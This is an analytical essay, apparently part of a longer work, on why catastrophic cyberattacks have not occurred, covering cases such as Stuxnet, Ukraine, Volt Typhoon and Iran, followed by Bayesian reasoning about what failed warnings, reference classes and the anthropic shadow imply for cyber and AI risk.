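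The 2016 blackout fits Maschmeyer's theory less well, because 31 months of preparation gave the attackers neither a lasting effect nor much control. Maschmeyer can reply that they were attempting the hardest kind of damage, but if every exception can be explained this way, the theory is difficult to disprove. He does say that an operation scoring high on speed, intensity and control together would count against it, as would attackers improving all three at once. None of the five operations met either condition, but five is a small sample, and the same group carried out four of them.

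He doubted that the 2016 attack was a rehearsal, partly because the attackers had never used those tools again. That side argument is weaker now, because they prepared a new version of the tools in 2022, although defenders stopped it.

Healey (2022) objected that the theory leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent. On this view, they should be least effective in a major war, which is the opposite of what warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor assume.

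### The organisation behind Stuxnet

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former US Navy officer, reached a similar conclusion from Stuxnet. He argued that weapons of this kind are so complex that they slightly favour strong countries over weak ones, and that defence is more feasible than people think. Many other commentators saw Stuxnet as the start of an era in which weak countries could threaten strong ones.

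He defended this view in *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), an exchange with Lucas Kello, an Oxford scholar who thinks computer networks favour attackers. If attacking is so easy, Lindsay asked, "where are all the major cyberattacks?" He cited a report that President George W. Bush had authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet, but it left out the staff, equipment and experience that the American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had.

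Iran's enrichment plant was poorly defended. It used default passwords and had not fixed publicly known flaws. The attackers still spent years on planning and reconnaissance, and they designed Stuxnet to make enrichment less efficient rather than to wreck the plant all at once. Lindsay infers that they were worried about getting caught. After Stuxnet was discovered, security experts around the world helped Iran for free.

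A cruder attack may take less work than Stuxnet did. Stuxnet's makers wanted the damage to look like bad luck, and an attacker who does not mind discovery can skip much of the work that required. The 11 days of preparation at the small Polish heating plant suggest this, but crude methods have so far produced only small effects.

Some of the slowness may come from institutions rather than technology. According to an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, takes weeks or months over operations that could contribute to a crisis within hours. The article attributes this to a patient culture inherited from the National Security Agency. If that is right, a government could speed up its attacks by reorganising. But Russian military intelligence, which has a reputation for taking risks, was slow too, so the American culture can't be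 the whole explanation.

### Restraint: what an attacker would gain

Erik Gartzke argues that people who warn of cyberwar show that an attack is possible without asking why anyone would want to carry one out. He points out that drivers waiting at a crossing could kill the pedestrians in front of them, but almost none do, because they would gain nothing.

Gartzke imagines that Japan's aircraft had attacked Pearl Harbor with "delay bombs", which disabled ships for only hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would have enraged the United States and soon faced its whole fleet. The raid would have made sense only as the opening of an invasion of the American mainland, which Japan could not carry out. Gartzke thinks most cyberattacks are like delay bombs, so a state that does not plan to follow up with troops has little reason to launch one.

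Cyberattacks are also hard to use as threats. A state that proves it can switch off an enemy's telephones shows the enemy what to repair, so Gartzke calls such abilities "use and lose". Stealth aircraft, by contrast, remained dangerous after the United States revealed them, because other countries were slow to find countermeasures. Anonymous threats have a further weakness, because a victim cannot give in to an attacker it cannot identify.

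Gartzke's argument explains well why states hold back, but it assumes that the attacker wants a political gain. Terrorists who want to kill would not care that the power comes back, so only difficulty or good defences can explain why they have failed. The argument also assumes that the damage is temporary. If an attack destroyed a transformer, the loss would last, and the argument would then apply no better to hackers than to bombers.

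### Fear of retaliation and of damage at home

James Lewis argued in a 2020 CSIS commentary that foreign governments cannot be sure of hiding from American investigators. In his view, they accept the risk of being identified for spying and limited pressure, but not for an attack that would bring massive retaliation. He named Russia and China as the only opponents able to do serious damage to the United States, and thought that neither would benefit from blacking out the country.

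Criminals have a different reason to hold back, which is that mass destruction would not make them money. Lewis was puzzled that nobody had hired the best of them as mercenaries, and suggested that either the Russian state or their own caution had stopped them. The Colonial Pipeline case supports him. After the fuel shortages began, the gang responsible said it wanted money and had not meant to cause trouble for society, and within days it said it was closing down. But wanting only money did not keep the gang from causing the disruption, which it seems to have badly misjudged.

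Attackers also have to consider damage to themselves. *Cyber Analogies* (Goldman and Arquilla, 2014), an essay collection for US Cyber Command, describes a British plan for economic warfare at the start of the First World War, which aimed to disrupt the trade and finance on which Germany relied. Britain stopped within weeks because the plan was also hurting neutral countries and Britain itself. A state that attacked the world's banks or cloud services today would run a similar risk. But NotPetya damaged Russian companies too, so an attacker who foresees this danger may accept or underestimate it.

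The political scientist Thomas Rid set out a related view in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, first an article and then a 2013 book. He defines an act of war as violent, political, and serving a purpose beyond the violence. He found no cyberattack that met all three conditions, and classed the known political attacks as espionage, sabotage or subversion (undermining trust in an institution or government). This describes the record well but explains it less well, because calling an attack sabotage puts no limit on its size. Hackers who opened a dam and drowned a city would be saboteurs by Rid's definition. Gartzke adds that the label matters little if cyberattacks can achieve what war does, and argues that they can't.

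### A norm that did not hold

Governments have also tried to agree on rules of restraint. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed on voluntary norms for peacetime. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their legal obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its services to the public. The General Assembly called on all members to follow the group's report on 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine.

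American prosecutors later charged Russian intelligence officers over that attack. Russia denied involvement, and because it was already supporting an armed conflict in eastern Ukraine, lawyers could dispute whether the attack took place in "peacetime". The second blackout and NotPetya followed within 18 months.

It is hard to name an attack that the norm prevented, because states that kept to it already had the reasons for restraint that Gartzke and Lewis describe. The norm did give other governments an agreed standard to cite when they accused Russia, but the American sanctions and charges after NotPetya were based on national law. The norm also covers damage rather than access, so a state can keep hidden access to another country's power grid for years without clearly breaking it.

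### Prevention and the year 2000 problem

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who warned of it can claim credit, since a warning that led people to prevent a disaster looks afterwards like a false alarm. The best-known test of this claim is the year 2000 problem, which involved no attacker. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so in 2000 they would read the date as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65 instead of 35. Experts feared that such errors would stop banks, power stations and air traffic.

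Governments and companies checked and rewrote their programs to fix the Y2K bug. Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300–600 billion. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented.

At a hospital in Sheffield, England, a program that had not been corrected for the year 2000 date problem got mothers' ages wrong when it calculated the risk of Down's syndrome, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results. Without repairs elsewhere, there would have been many more errors of this kind, and programmers who fixed the old systems of large banks probably prevented serious ones.

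The whole sum may not have been necessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, and many small businesses did almost nothing, yet none of them had disasters. If the flaw had been as dangerous as in the worst forecasts, some of these countries and businesses should have had visible trouble.

The comparison is imperfect because some of these countries depended less on computers or had newer ones. Those that started late could copy methods that others had already developed, and they received corrected software from the same American suppliers. The repairs probably mattered, and the richest countries probably did more checking than they needed. But nobody left a large American bank's systems unrepaired for comparison, so the size of the disaster that programmers prevented remains a guess.

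Cyberattacks are harder to prevent than the year 2000 problem was. That problem had a known date, and each program had to be fixed only once. Attackers look for whatever the defenders missed, and they try again if they fail.

### Did defences stop a cyber catastrophe?

Defences have stopped individual attacks. Ukrainian defenders blocked the planned blackout of April 2022, and security software blocked the wiper at the large Polish heating plant. But prevention explains less well why badly defended targets, such as small water utilities and many poorer countries, did not suffer a catastrophe despite years of weak security.

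Costa Rica comes closest to the pattern we would expect if prevention explained the absence of a catastrophic attack. In April 2022 criminals attacked its finance ministry and other agencies. The new president declared a national emergency in May, and a second group then attacked the public health service. Some tax and customs systems were down for weeks. Staff went back to paper, so trade and medical care continued, but slowly and with many cancelled appointments. The damage was worse than anything criminals have done to a whole government in a richer country, but it did not cause mass casualties or leave the country without essential services.

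The warnings themselves are evidence that prevention does not fully explain why no catastrophic attack has happened. In 2014, more than 20 years after Schwartau's testimony, Goldman and Arquilla wrote that a mass-disruptive attack was becoming more likely and that "current defenses are inadequate". They cited untrained and insufficient staff, unclear authority, and companies that concealed intrusions. Unless they exaggerated the problem, something other than good defences had kept the country safe until then.

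Lewis describes an unnamed man who wrote one of the first reports, in the 1990s, to warn of a cyber catastrophe. When someone later asked why he had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor when it was clear that none was coming, he said he had hoped to "scare people into action". Lewis thought this might have been a reasonable strategy at the time, but no longer. The anecdote is second-hand and concerns one author, so it is weak evidence of what other early warners believed. It does show why prevention is a convenient defence, since people can claim their warnings prevented a disaster whether or not they ever expected one.

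### Volt Typhoon and the war that has not come

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers it called Volt Typhoon had broken into infrastructure organisations in the United States, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had got into communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had stayed in some networks for at least five years. The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and tools already on the victims' computers, so there was little malware to find.

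The agencies concluded that this was pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access in peacetime to disrupt systems later. They based this partly on the choice of targets. One victim was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers stayed in the network for more than 300 days in 2023. A utility of that size has few secrets worth stealing, but the hackers took information on how it operates its equipment. China denies any involvement, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that at a private meeting the year before, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

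Volt Typhoon is strong evidence that a capable state is preparing for disruption and that peacetime calm does not mean a lack of interest. It is weaker evidence that the disruption would succeed, because the public findings concern access, and the Ukrainian cases show how much work remains after an attacker gets in. Gartzke's "use and lose" applies in part. Once the campaign was public, the FBI obtained court orders to delete the group's malware from hundreds of home and office routers that it had used as cover. But the agencies could not promise that they had found every intrusion, so China may have kept some access, and the exposure may have given the United States a new reason for caution.

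James Wirtz, a political scientist, argued in a chapter of *Cyber Analogies* that a state might use such access for a surprise cyberattack if it expected to lose an ordinary war against the United States. It could paralyse American forces for a short time, seize what it wants and then offer peace. Washington would have to choose between accepting the loss and starting a costly war to reverse it. American commanders would be likely to dismiss signs of the plan, because attacking a much stronger country looks irrational. Wirtz thinks the Pearl Harbor comparison is useful once people get the history right. The 1941 attack came at the end of a long crisis and was part of a larger military plan.

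Wirtz therefore expects no attack in quiet times, but he gives a plausible reason for someone to take the risk in a crisis. His attacker wants few deaths, however, because mass killing, such as the derailed trains and poisoned water Panetta warned of, would make the United States more likely to fight. The attack Wirtz describes could change the outcome of a war without being a cyber catastrophe.

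Perkovich and Levite wrote in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017) that states already had plans to use hacking alongside other weapons in large military campaigns. Two recent wars give some idea of how much hacking contributes.

### Ukraine in 2022

Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 by presenting Ukraine with a fait accompli, as in Wirtz's scenario. Maschmeyer found no evidence that hacking contributed to the seizure or to Russia's gains in eastern Ukraine that year. About an hour before the full invasion of 24 February 2022, however, Russian hackers attacked Viasat's satellite network. They got in through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe stopped working, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

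The timing and the target fit Wirtz's prediction well, but the attack did not give Russia a quick victory. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the army had relied mainly on other links and used the satellites as a backup. Russia was also the stronger side, whereas Wirtz had expected the attacker to be the weaker one. Gartzke had predicted that hacking would appeal most to strong states attacking weaker ones, and the invasion supports him on this point.

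Hackers caused a larger disruption in December 2023, when they erased thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest mobile phone company. About 24 million customers lost service, some for several days. Ukraine's security service said the intruders had been in the network since at least May. This is probably the closest hackers have come to paralysing a country at war. Customers switched to other networks where they could, and the company restored most services in just over a week.

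Restraint alone does not easily explain why Russia achieved much less in Ukraine with cyberattacks than with missiles. Russia had years of practice, and it was already bombing power stations, so it had no reason to spare them from hackers. The best explanation is that doing serious damage by cyberattack is difficult, especially against defenders who also had years of practice and had moved important government data to data centres abroad. Russia may have kept some attacks in reserve for a war with NATO, but it is hard to see why it would have held back any that could have won the war it was fighting.

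### Iran in 2026

In 2020 Lewis judged that Iran might become able to cause major damage by hacking, but would do so only once it had decided on a major armed conflict with the United States. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. This removed much of Iran's reason for restraint, because it no longer had a war to avoid.

The known results have been modest. Even if Iran was behind both the July shutdown of a small British power plant and the attack on American water utilities around the same time, neither came close to a catastrophe, and both came months after the fighting began. They do not look like attacks prepared for the start of the war, although Iran did not choose when it began. Iran may also have feared that a deadly attack on American civilians would bring retaliation worse than the bombing it already faced. The simpler explanation is that a catastrophic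 attack was too difficult for Iran, which Lewis had never counted among the most capable states.

The United States had prepared for such a conflict long before. The New York Times reported in 2016 that US planners had developed a way to disable parts of Iran's power grid, air defences and communications by hacking if nuclear talks failed. There is no detailed public account of how much hacking contributed to the campaign ten years later. A national blackout lasting weeks would be hard to keep secret, although a disabled radar could go unreported. Russia's missile campaign had already suggested that a country has less need to hack a power station if it can bomb it.

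Neither war was between two of the most capable states. Maschmeyer himself names the rivalry between the United States and China as a case where hacking could matter more. Both have nuclear weapons, which makes open force extremely dangerous, and they are close enough in strength for a small advantage to matter. It therefore remains possible that China has launched no catastrophic cyberattack because it has had no occasion to, and only a war or a very serious crisis would test that explanation.

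### What would survive a change in technology

Most of the reasons states hold back from catastrophic cyberattacks would still apply if hacking tools improved. A government that gains nothing from blacking out its rival would still gain nothing if blackouts became easier to cause, and it would still have to fear missiles in return. The part of Gartzke's argument that rests on quick repair is less secure, because a tool that reliably destroyed heavy equipment would cause damage that takes a long time to repair.

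Restraint also has to hold for every group capable of a catastrophic attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one in a thousand chance of trying one in a given year. With five such groups, the chance that at least one tries is about 0.5% a year. With fifty, it is nearly 5%, even if no group becomes more reckless. The new groups might also include some that have no country to lose and no interest in bargaining.

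Whether an attacker has an occasion to launch a catastrophic cyberattack depends on politics, so technology alone would not create one. China seems to have needed years of hidden access to prepare for a possible war. But with faster tools, an attacker might need only days, and could wait until a crisis had begun to decide whether to attack.

Difficulty is the explanation that better tools could weaken most. Much of it comes from the time skilled people need to learn how an unfamiliar system works, and AI or other tools might do that work instead. Attackers would still rarely be able to rehearse on the real equipment, and a larger operation would still give more people a chance to notice it. According to Georgia Tech's *Associate Professor Jon Lindsay's New Book*, Lindsay's later book *Age of Deception* argues that success in secret operations depends less on sophisticated technology than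 on political context, and that hackers, like spies, rely on clandestine organisations. If he is right, better software alone would not give a small group the abilities of an intelligence service.

A tool that finds flaws could strengthen or weaken prevention, because both defenders and attackers can use it. Defenders have the advantage of being free to search their own systems openly, but a power company may need months to test and install a repair, while an attacker can use the flaw as soon as it is known.

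The wars in Ukraine and Iran suggest that the difficulty of a catastrophic cyberattack has held Russia and Iran back more than restraint has, at least in wartime. For China, the evidence points more towards restraint and the lack of a war. A long record without catastrophe is therefore more reassuring about attackers who lack a motive than about those who have so far lacked the skill.

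## What failed warnings allow one to infer

People draw two conclusions from the cyber record and often treat them as one. The first is that a cyber catastrophe is unlikely, because decades have passed without one. The second is that the next warning deserves little attention, because earlier ones failed. The decades without a catastrophe would be the same evidence about the risk if nobody had issued a warning. The failed warnings are mainly evidence about the people who issued them. A country's risk can be high or low whether its forecasters are excellent or raise the alarm at random.

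### Thirty quiet years

Suppose catastrophic cyberattacks happen at a constant average rate, and an analyst starts by treating three rates as equally likely: 0.1 a year (one attack per decade), 0.01 (one per century) and 0.001 (one per millennium). If the rate is λ, the chance of t years without an attack is e^(−λt). For 30 years, the three rates give chances of e^(−3), e^(−0.3) and e^(−0.03).

Bayes's theorem is the standard rule for revising probabilities. The analyst multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of what happened if that hypothesis were true, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

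| Rate per year | Starting probability | Chance of 30 quiet years | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.050 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 0.741 | 42% |
| 0.001 | 33% | 0.970 | 55% |

The 30 quiet years come close to ruling out a rate of one attack per decade. They barely help distinguish one per century from one per millennium, because both rates make 30 quiet years likely. It would take about 256 quiet years to favour one per millennium over one per century by a factor of ten.

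The record still lowers the estimated chance of an attack in the coming year, averaged over the three rates, from about 3.5% to 0.7%. More than a third of that 0.7% comes from the highest rate, although the analyst now gives it a probability of only 3%. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who began by giving the rate of one attack per decade a probability of 90%, and split the rest equally between the other two, would still give it 34%.

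The rule of three gives an upper limit on the yearly rate of attacks without requiring starting probabilities. The limit is the rate at which 30 years without an attack would have only a 5% chance. Solving e^(−30λ) = 0.05 gives a rate of almost exactly 3/30, or 0.1 a year. In general, after n years without an event, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. This limit applies only to how often attacks happen, and with heavy-tailed losses a single attack could cause greater losses than all the earlier ones combined.

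The probability that the true rate is below 0.1 need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before considering the record. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates this with a medical test. If fewer than 1% of ill patients test negative, a negative result rules out the disease "at 99% confidence". But a doctor who was already almost certain that the patient was ill may reasonably still think so. If the doctor was 99% sure before the test, and 1% of ill patients and all healthy patients test negative, the probability of illness after a negative result is about 50%.

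For natural hazards, the same reasoning can give much tighter limits. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed to estimate the natural risk of extinction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 67,000 a year. According to Thomas, they found that survival that long would be a million times more likely if the annual risk were one in 100 million than if it were seven in 100,000.

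### When conditions change

These calculations assume that the rate stays constant. If something fundamental changed a year ago, only the one quiet year since then counts, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of three attacks a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in any given year would be 95%, so the limit excludes almost nothing. The analyst who started with three equally likely rates would move from 33% on each to 31%, 34% and 35%.

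But conditions rarely all change at once. Fear of retaliation, for example, would persist even if hacking tools improved. If there is good reason to think that a new tool makes attacks at most five times as frequent, the old limit of 0.1 rises to 0.5, which is looser but still useful. Anyone who wants to discard the old record completely has to explain why none of the earlier obstacles still applies. Otherwise a forecaster could dismiss any number of failed warnings by claiming each year that conditions had changed.

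A warning about what would happen after some event is not tested until that event occurs. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, which would design better ones again. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that this "intelligence explosion" has gone sixty years without empirical validation. But the years before anyone builds such a machine are little evidence of whether Good was right, just as the absence of plane crashes before aeroplanes existed is not evidence that flying is safe. The sixty years do count against anyone who expected the machine to arrive sooner.

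The immediate danger can even grow during a period when nothing bad happens. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone who keeps increasing the dose of a drug. A friend warns at 100, 250 and 500 milligrams that the dose might be unsafe, and each time nothing happens. At 1,000 milligrams the person dies. The friend had warned that one of the doses might be too high, without predicting death at any particular dose.

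Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that all four doses are harmless, and a 12.5% chance for each dose that it is the first lethal one. After three safe doses, the chance that all four are harmless has risen from 50% to 80%, but the chance that the fourth is lethal has also risen, from 12.5% to 20%. The person taking the drug has good reason to think the friend was probably wrong, even though the next dose is more likely to kill than the first was.

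### What a failed warning shows

How much a warning should change anyone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the warning is if danger is coming than if it is not. Suppose that prominent warnings appear in 90% of the years in which a catastrophe happens and in 85% of the years in which none does. The ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If the risk before the warning was 2%, the risk after it is

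(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.85) = 2.1%.

The warning barely changes the estimated risk, because people would probably have issued one anyway. In this example, a year without warnings would be more informative, lowering the estimate from 2% to about 1.3%.

With the same numbers, a long run of failed warnings is quite compatible with a real danger. At a constant risk of 2% a year, there is about a 55% chance of 30 years without a catastrophe, and these forecasters would issue about 25 false alarms in that time. Someone who ignores the warnings should therefore return to the risk they would have estimated without them, which is 2% a year here, not zero. The failure of such a warning is weak evidence of safety, just as the warning itself was weak evidence of danger. The years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence of safety, but anyone who has already lowered the estimated risk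 because of them would be counting them twice by lowering it again for each failed warning.

Failed warnings can tell us much more about the forecaster than about the hazard. Suppose a new forecaster is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful forecasters raise false alarms in 5% of safe years and careless ones in 85%. After one false alarm, the chance that the forecaster is careless rises from 50% to 94%. If both kinds warn of 90% of catastrophes, a careful forecaster's warning would raise our estimate of a 2% risk to about 27%, while a careless one's would raise it only to 2.1%. It is reasonable to give much less weight to someone's warnings after a clear failure, but an unreliable person's warning does not make the hazard smaller.

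Two features of the cyber record weaken even this verdict on the forecasters. Few warnings had a deadline, so few could fail. The warnings also came from many people who used different methods, so Gartner's failed forecast of deaths does not discredit an engineer who has tested a particular protective relay.

### Alexander's coffee argument

Sceptics often compare fears about AI with earlier fears about technology that now look foolish. The blog post *the doomers were right* cites Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. In a 2024 essay, Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and said he could not understand why intelligent people found it convincing. As he described it, the argument is that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. He compared this to reasoning that AI must be a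 fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander looked for a better argument behind the coffee example. It might show that alarms can be wrong, but that refutes only someone who is completely certain of disaster. It might also remind readers of many other needless panics. Alexander replied that people have worried too little about other things, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, and that nobody has shown which mistake is more common. Finally, the example could be one small piece of evidence among many, but then its weight depends on how the speaker found it. Someone who looks for a harmless technology that people once feared will find one whether or not AI is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

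Alexander admitted that people on his own side argue the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. The story shows that a confident expert can be wrong, but it is little evidence about whether superintelligent AI is possible. Alexander added that coffee is a poor example even for sceptics, because kings and queens had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did organise revolutions in them.

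Some of Alexander's readers offered stronger versions of the argument. One suggested that people are really applying the rule that most threats turn out to be exaggerated when the person describing them gains from being believed. That rule makes sense for a security company that publishes an alarming forecast next to an advertisement for its conferences. It works less well for someone who gives something up to warn others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton left Google mainly to be free to criticise the company, and that he was worried about the potentially devastating effects of its AI systems. Other readers thought the coffee example stands for a general distrust of experts or long-range predictions. That reply would be strong if someone had collected such predictions fairly and counted how many came true.

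Alexander is right about coffee, but his objection is weaker against the cyber record. That record is a long series of forecasts on one subject, including the milder predictions that came true, rather than a single case chosen because it ended well. This makes it better evidence of how experts forecast cyberattacks, but how much it shows about AI is still unclear.

Academic philosophers have written little about the argument from past false alarms. Swoboda and colleagues did not include it among the three objections to AI extinction risk that they considered most popular, and they found hardly any scholarly work that develops the sceptical case systematically. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) write that using the past to dismiss AI risk "stands on shaky ground". But they classify sceptical views by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they assume from the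 start that the sceptics are wrong. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post written to help people answer sceptics, gives the argument more credit. It calls the record of failed doomsday prophets a "technically valid, yet weak argument", useful for someone who knows nothing else about the subject but obsolete once that person looks at the specific evidence.

### Which past cases to count

Any argument from past cases depends on the reference class, the set of cases to which the new one is compared. The narrowest obvious choice is dated forecasts of cyber disaster. None of the five forecasts scored earlier clearly came true, but five is a small sample. Even if the forecasts had been independent, forecasters who were right 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of getting all five wrong. The forecasts were not independent, which makes the evidence weaker still.

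Including every alarm about technology would give a much larger sample, but no complete list exists, and people remember the amusing ones. They also disagree about which ones failed. *the doomers were right* mentions fears that television would stop people reading, that machines would put textile workers out of work and that books would weaken memory. Textile machines made cloth cheaper and society richer, but many hand weavers lost their livelihoods. Whether that alarm counts as false depends on whether it was about the weavers or the whole country.

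A third possible reference class is cases in which a new capability did what people had feared, such as the use of nuclear chain reactions in bombs. This class cannot provide a base rate, because cases are included only if they ended in harm. But one can look for what these capabilities had in common and check whether coffee or hacking lacked it.

Much of the disagreement about AI is over which reference class it belongs to. People who expect it to behave like earlier technologies think most fears about it will fade, while people who think it differs in some decisive way see little point in counting earlier alarms. Neither side can settle this by adding more of its preferred examples. Past cases are informative about a new one when the reason they turned out as they did also applies to it. For example, if cyber catastrophes have not happened because attackers feared retaliation, their absence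 is some evidence about other weapons that states control, but little evidence about accidents.

Someone who is unsure which reference class applies can combine several, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one. Suppose they give 90% to a class that implies a risk of 0.1% a year and 10% to one that implies 10% a year. The combined risk is about 1.1% a year, or eleven times the figure from the class they favor. A small doubt about the choice of class can therefore matter more than counting cases precisely within it.

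### Catastrophes that leave no observers

One objection to learning from the absence of extinction is that if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to examine the record. Every living observer therefore finds a history without extinction, however dangerous the world is. The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* raises this objection against the political scientist Ryan Briggs, who had pointed out that predictions of the end of the world have always failed.

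The idea comes from research on natural disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of events that destroy observers, such as large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already set out a simple version. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. For people who exist afterwards, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

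PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the result is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The true chance of the catastrophe was 50%, 5.5 times the chance that survivors would find one in their past. As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to the whole planet. They argued that life's survival for nearly 4 billion years cannot by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare, so they used the date of Earth's formation to set an upper limit on how often they occur.

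Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the formula but thinks people have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The formula gives the number of past catastrophes that survivors should expect if they already know P. Scientists instead know the record and want to estimate P. Humanity's long survival suggests that P is low. But survivors tend to have had unusually quiet histories, so given that survival, the eruptions in the record suggest that P is higher than their frequency. Thomas shows that these effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a good estimate if the record is long enough.

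In one of his examples, a man tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is fair. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it stays silent. Silence is more likely when there are few heads, but once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence adds nothing to what he knows about the coin. Similarly, once scientists have counted the eruptions, survival adds nothing to what they know about how likely eruptions are.

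A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that the man could have heard a bark, whereas nobody could have observed their own extinction. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who studies Earth. She could have found humanity extinct, so finding it alive is good evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human scientist with the same data has no reason to conclude otherwise.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay whose author was "extremely uncertain", makes a similar point with two guns. One fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 for those who switch. If players could learn nothing from surviving the first round, the choice of gun for the second would not matter. One commenter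 objected that the analysis should include only the worlds in which observers exist, but later withdrew the objection.

The shadow returns under some assumptions about how people should reason about their own existence. According to the essay, there must be a very large number of inhabited planets, and observers must compare themselves only with others at the same point in their planet's history. Thomas also concedes that his argument depends on a disputed view of when people should match their beliefs to known chances. The objectors still seem to have the better case, because they can explain why the shadow looks convincing and where the reasoning goes wrong.

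*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* considers a catastrophe caused by humans. Suppose a cold war brings either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, with both equally likely beforehand. By ordinary reasoning, people who live after it should think the higher risk only about 1% likely, because survival was 90 times as likely under the lower one. Suppose also that a billion people live before the war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. The self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which people treat themselves as a random choice from everyone who ever lives, then gives the same answer.

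This dispute does not affect the cyber record, because a cyberattack that killed thousands of people or blacked out a country for weeks would leave survivors who could record it. In Ćirković's formula, Q would be 1 and the expression would reduce to P, so nothing is hidden. The thirty years without such an attack therefore count in full as evidence. For AI, the shadow could hide a catastrophe only in years when an AI system was able to cause extinction.

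### When a small chance justifies action

A low probability is not always a reason to do nothing. A precaution is worth its cost when

probability of the event × share of the risk removed × loss > cost of the precaution.

Suppose a programme to protect the power grid costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of an attack that would cost $500 billion. It pays for itself if the yearly risk of an attack is above 0.4%. The analyst with three possible rates began with a risk of 3.5%, which makes the programme worth about $8.8 billion a year. After 30 quiet years, the analyst's estimate of the risk falls to about 0.7%, and the programme is worth about $1.9 billion a year, still more than it costs. For someone certain that the rate is one attack per millennium, the programme is worth only $250 million a year, which is less than it costs.

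A vague warning rarely changes such a decision. If it raises the estimated risk from 2% to 2.1%, the programme's value rises from $5 billion to about $5.3 billion, so the decision changes only if the programme costs between those two amounts.

The formula is hardest to use when nobody can estimate the probability. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accused the economist Tyler Cowen of moving from "we have no idea what AI will do" to "it will be fine". Complete uncertainty supports neither that conclusion nor a prediction of disaster, though people who warn of disaster sometimes argue that its probability must at least be "nontrivial". *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, objects that if a claim was implausible to begin with and the evidence for it is thin, its probability should stay low. When the possible loss is enormous, multiplying it by an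 invented 1% can justify almost any expense, whereas a probability of one in a million would justify spending 10,000 times less.

False alarms also do harm beyond wasting money on unnecessary precautions. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, argues that premature claims about human-level AI made governments eager to have it and led them to use unreliable systems in war. He also fears that, after these false alarms, people will ignore the warning when such an AI really arrives.

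The claim that failed warnings reduce trust is the easier of the two to defend, since one clear failure can justifiably destroy most of a forecaster's credibility. The claim that warnings increase enthusiasm for AI is less certain. Swoboda and colleagues examined a similar claim, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and found no evidence for it. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry.

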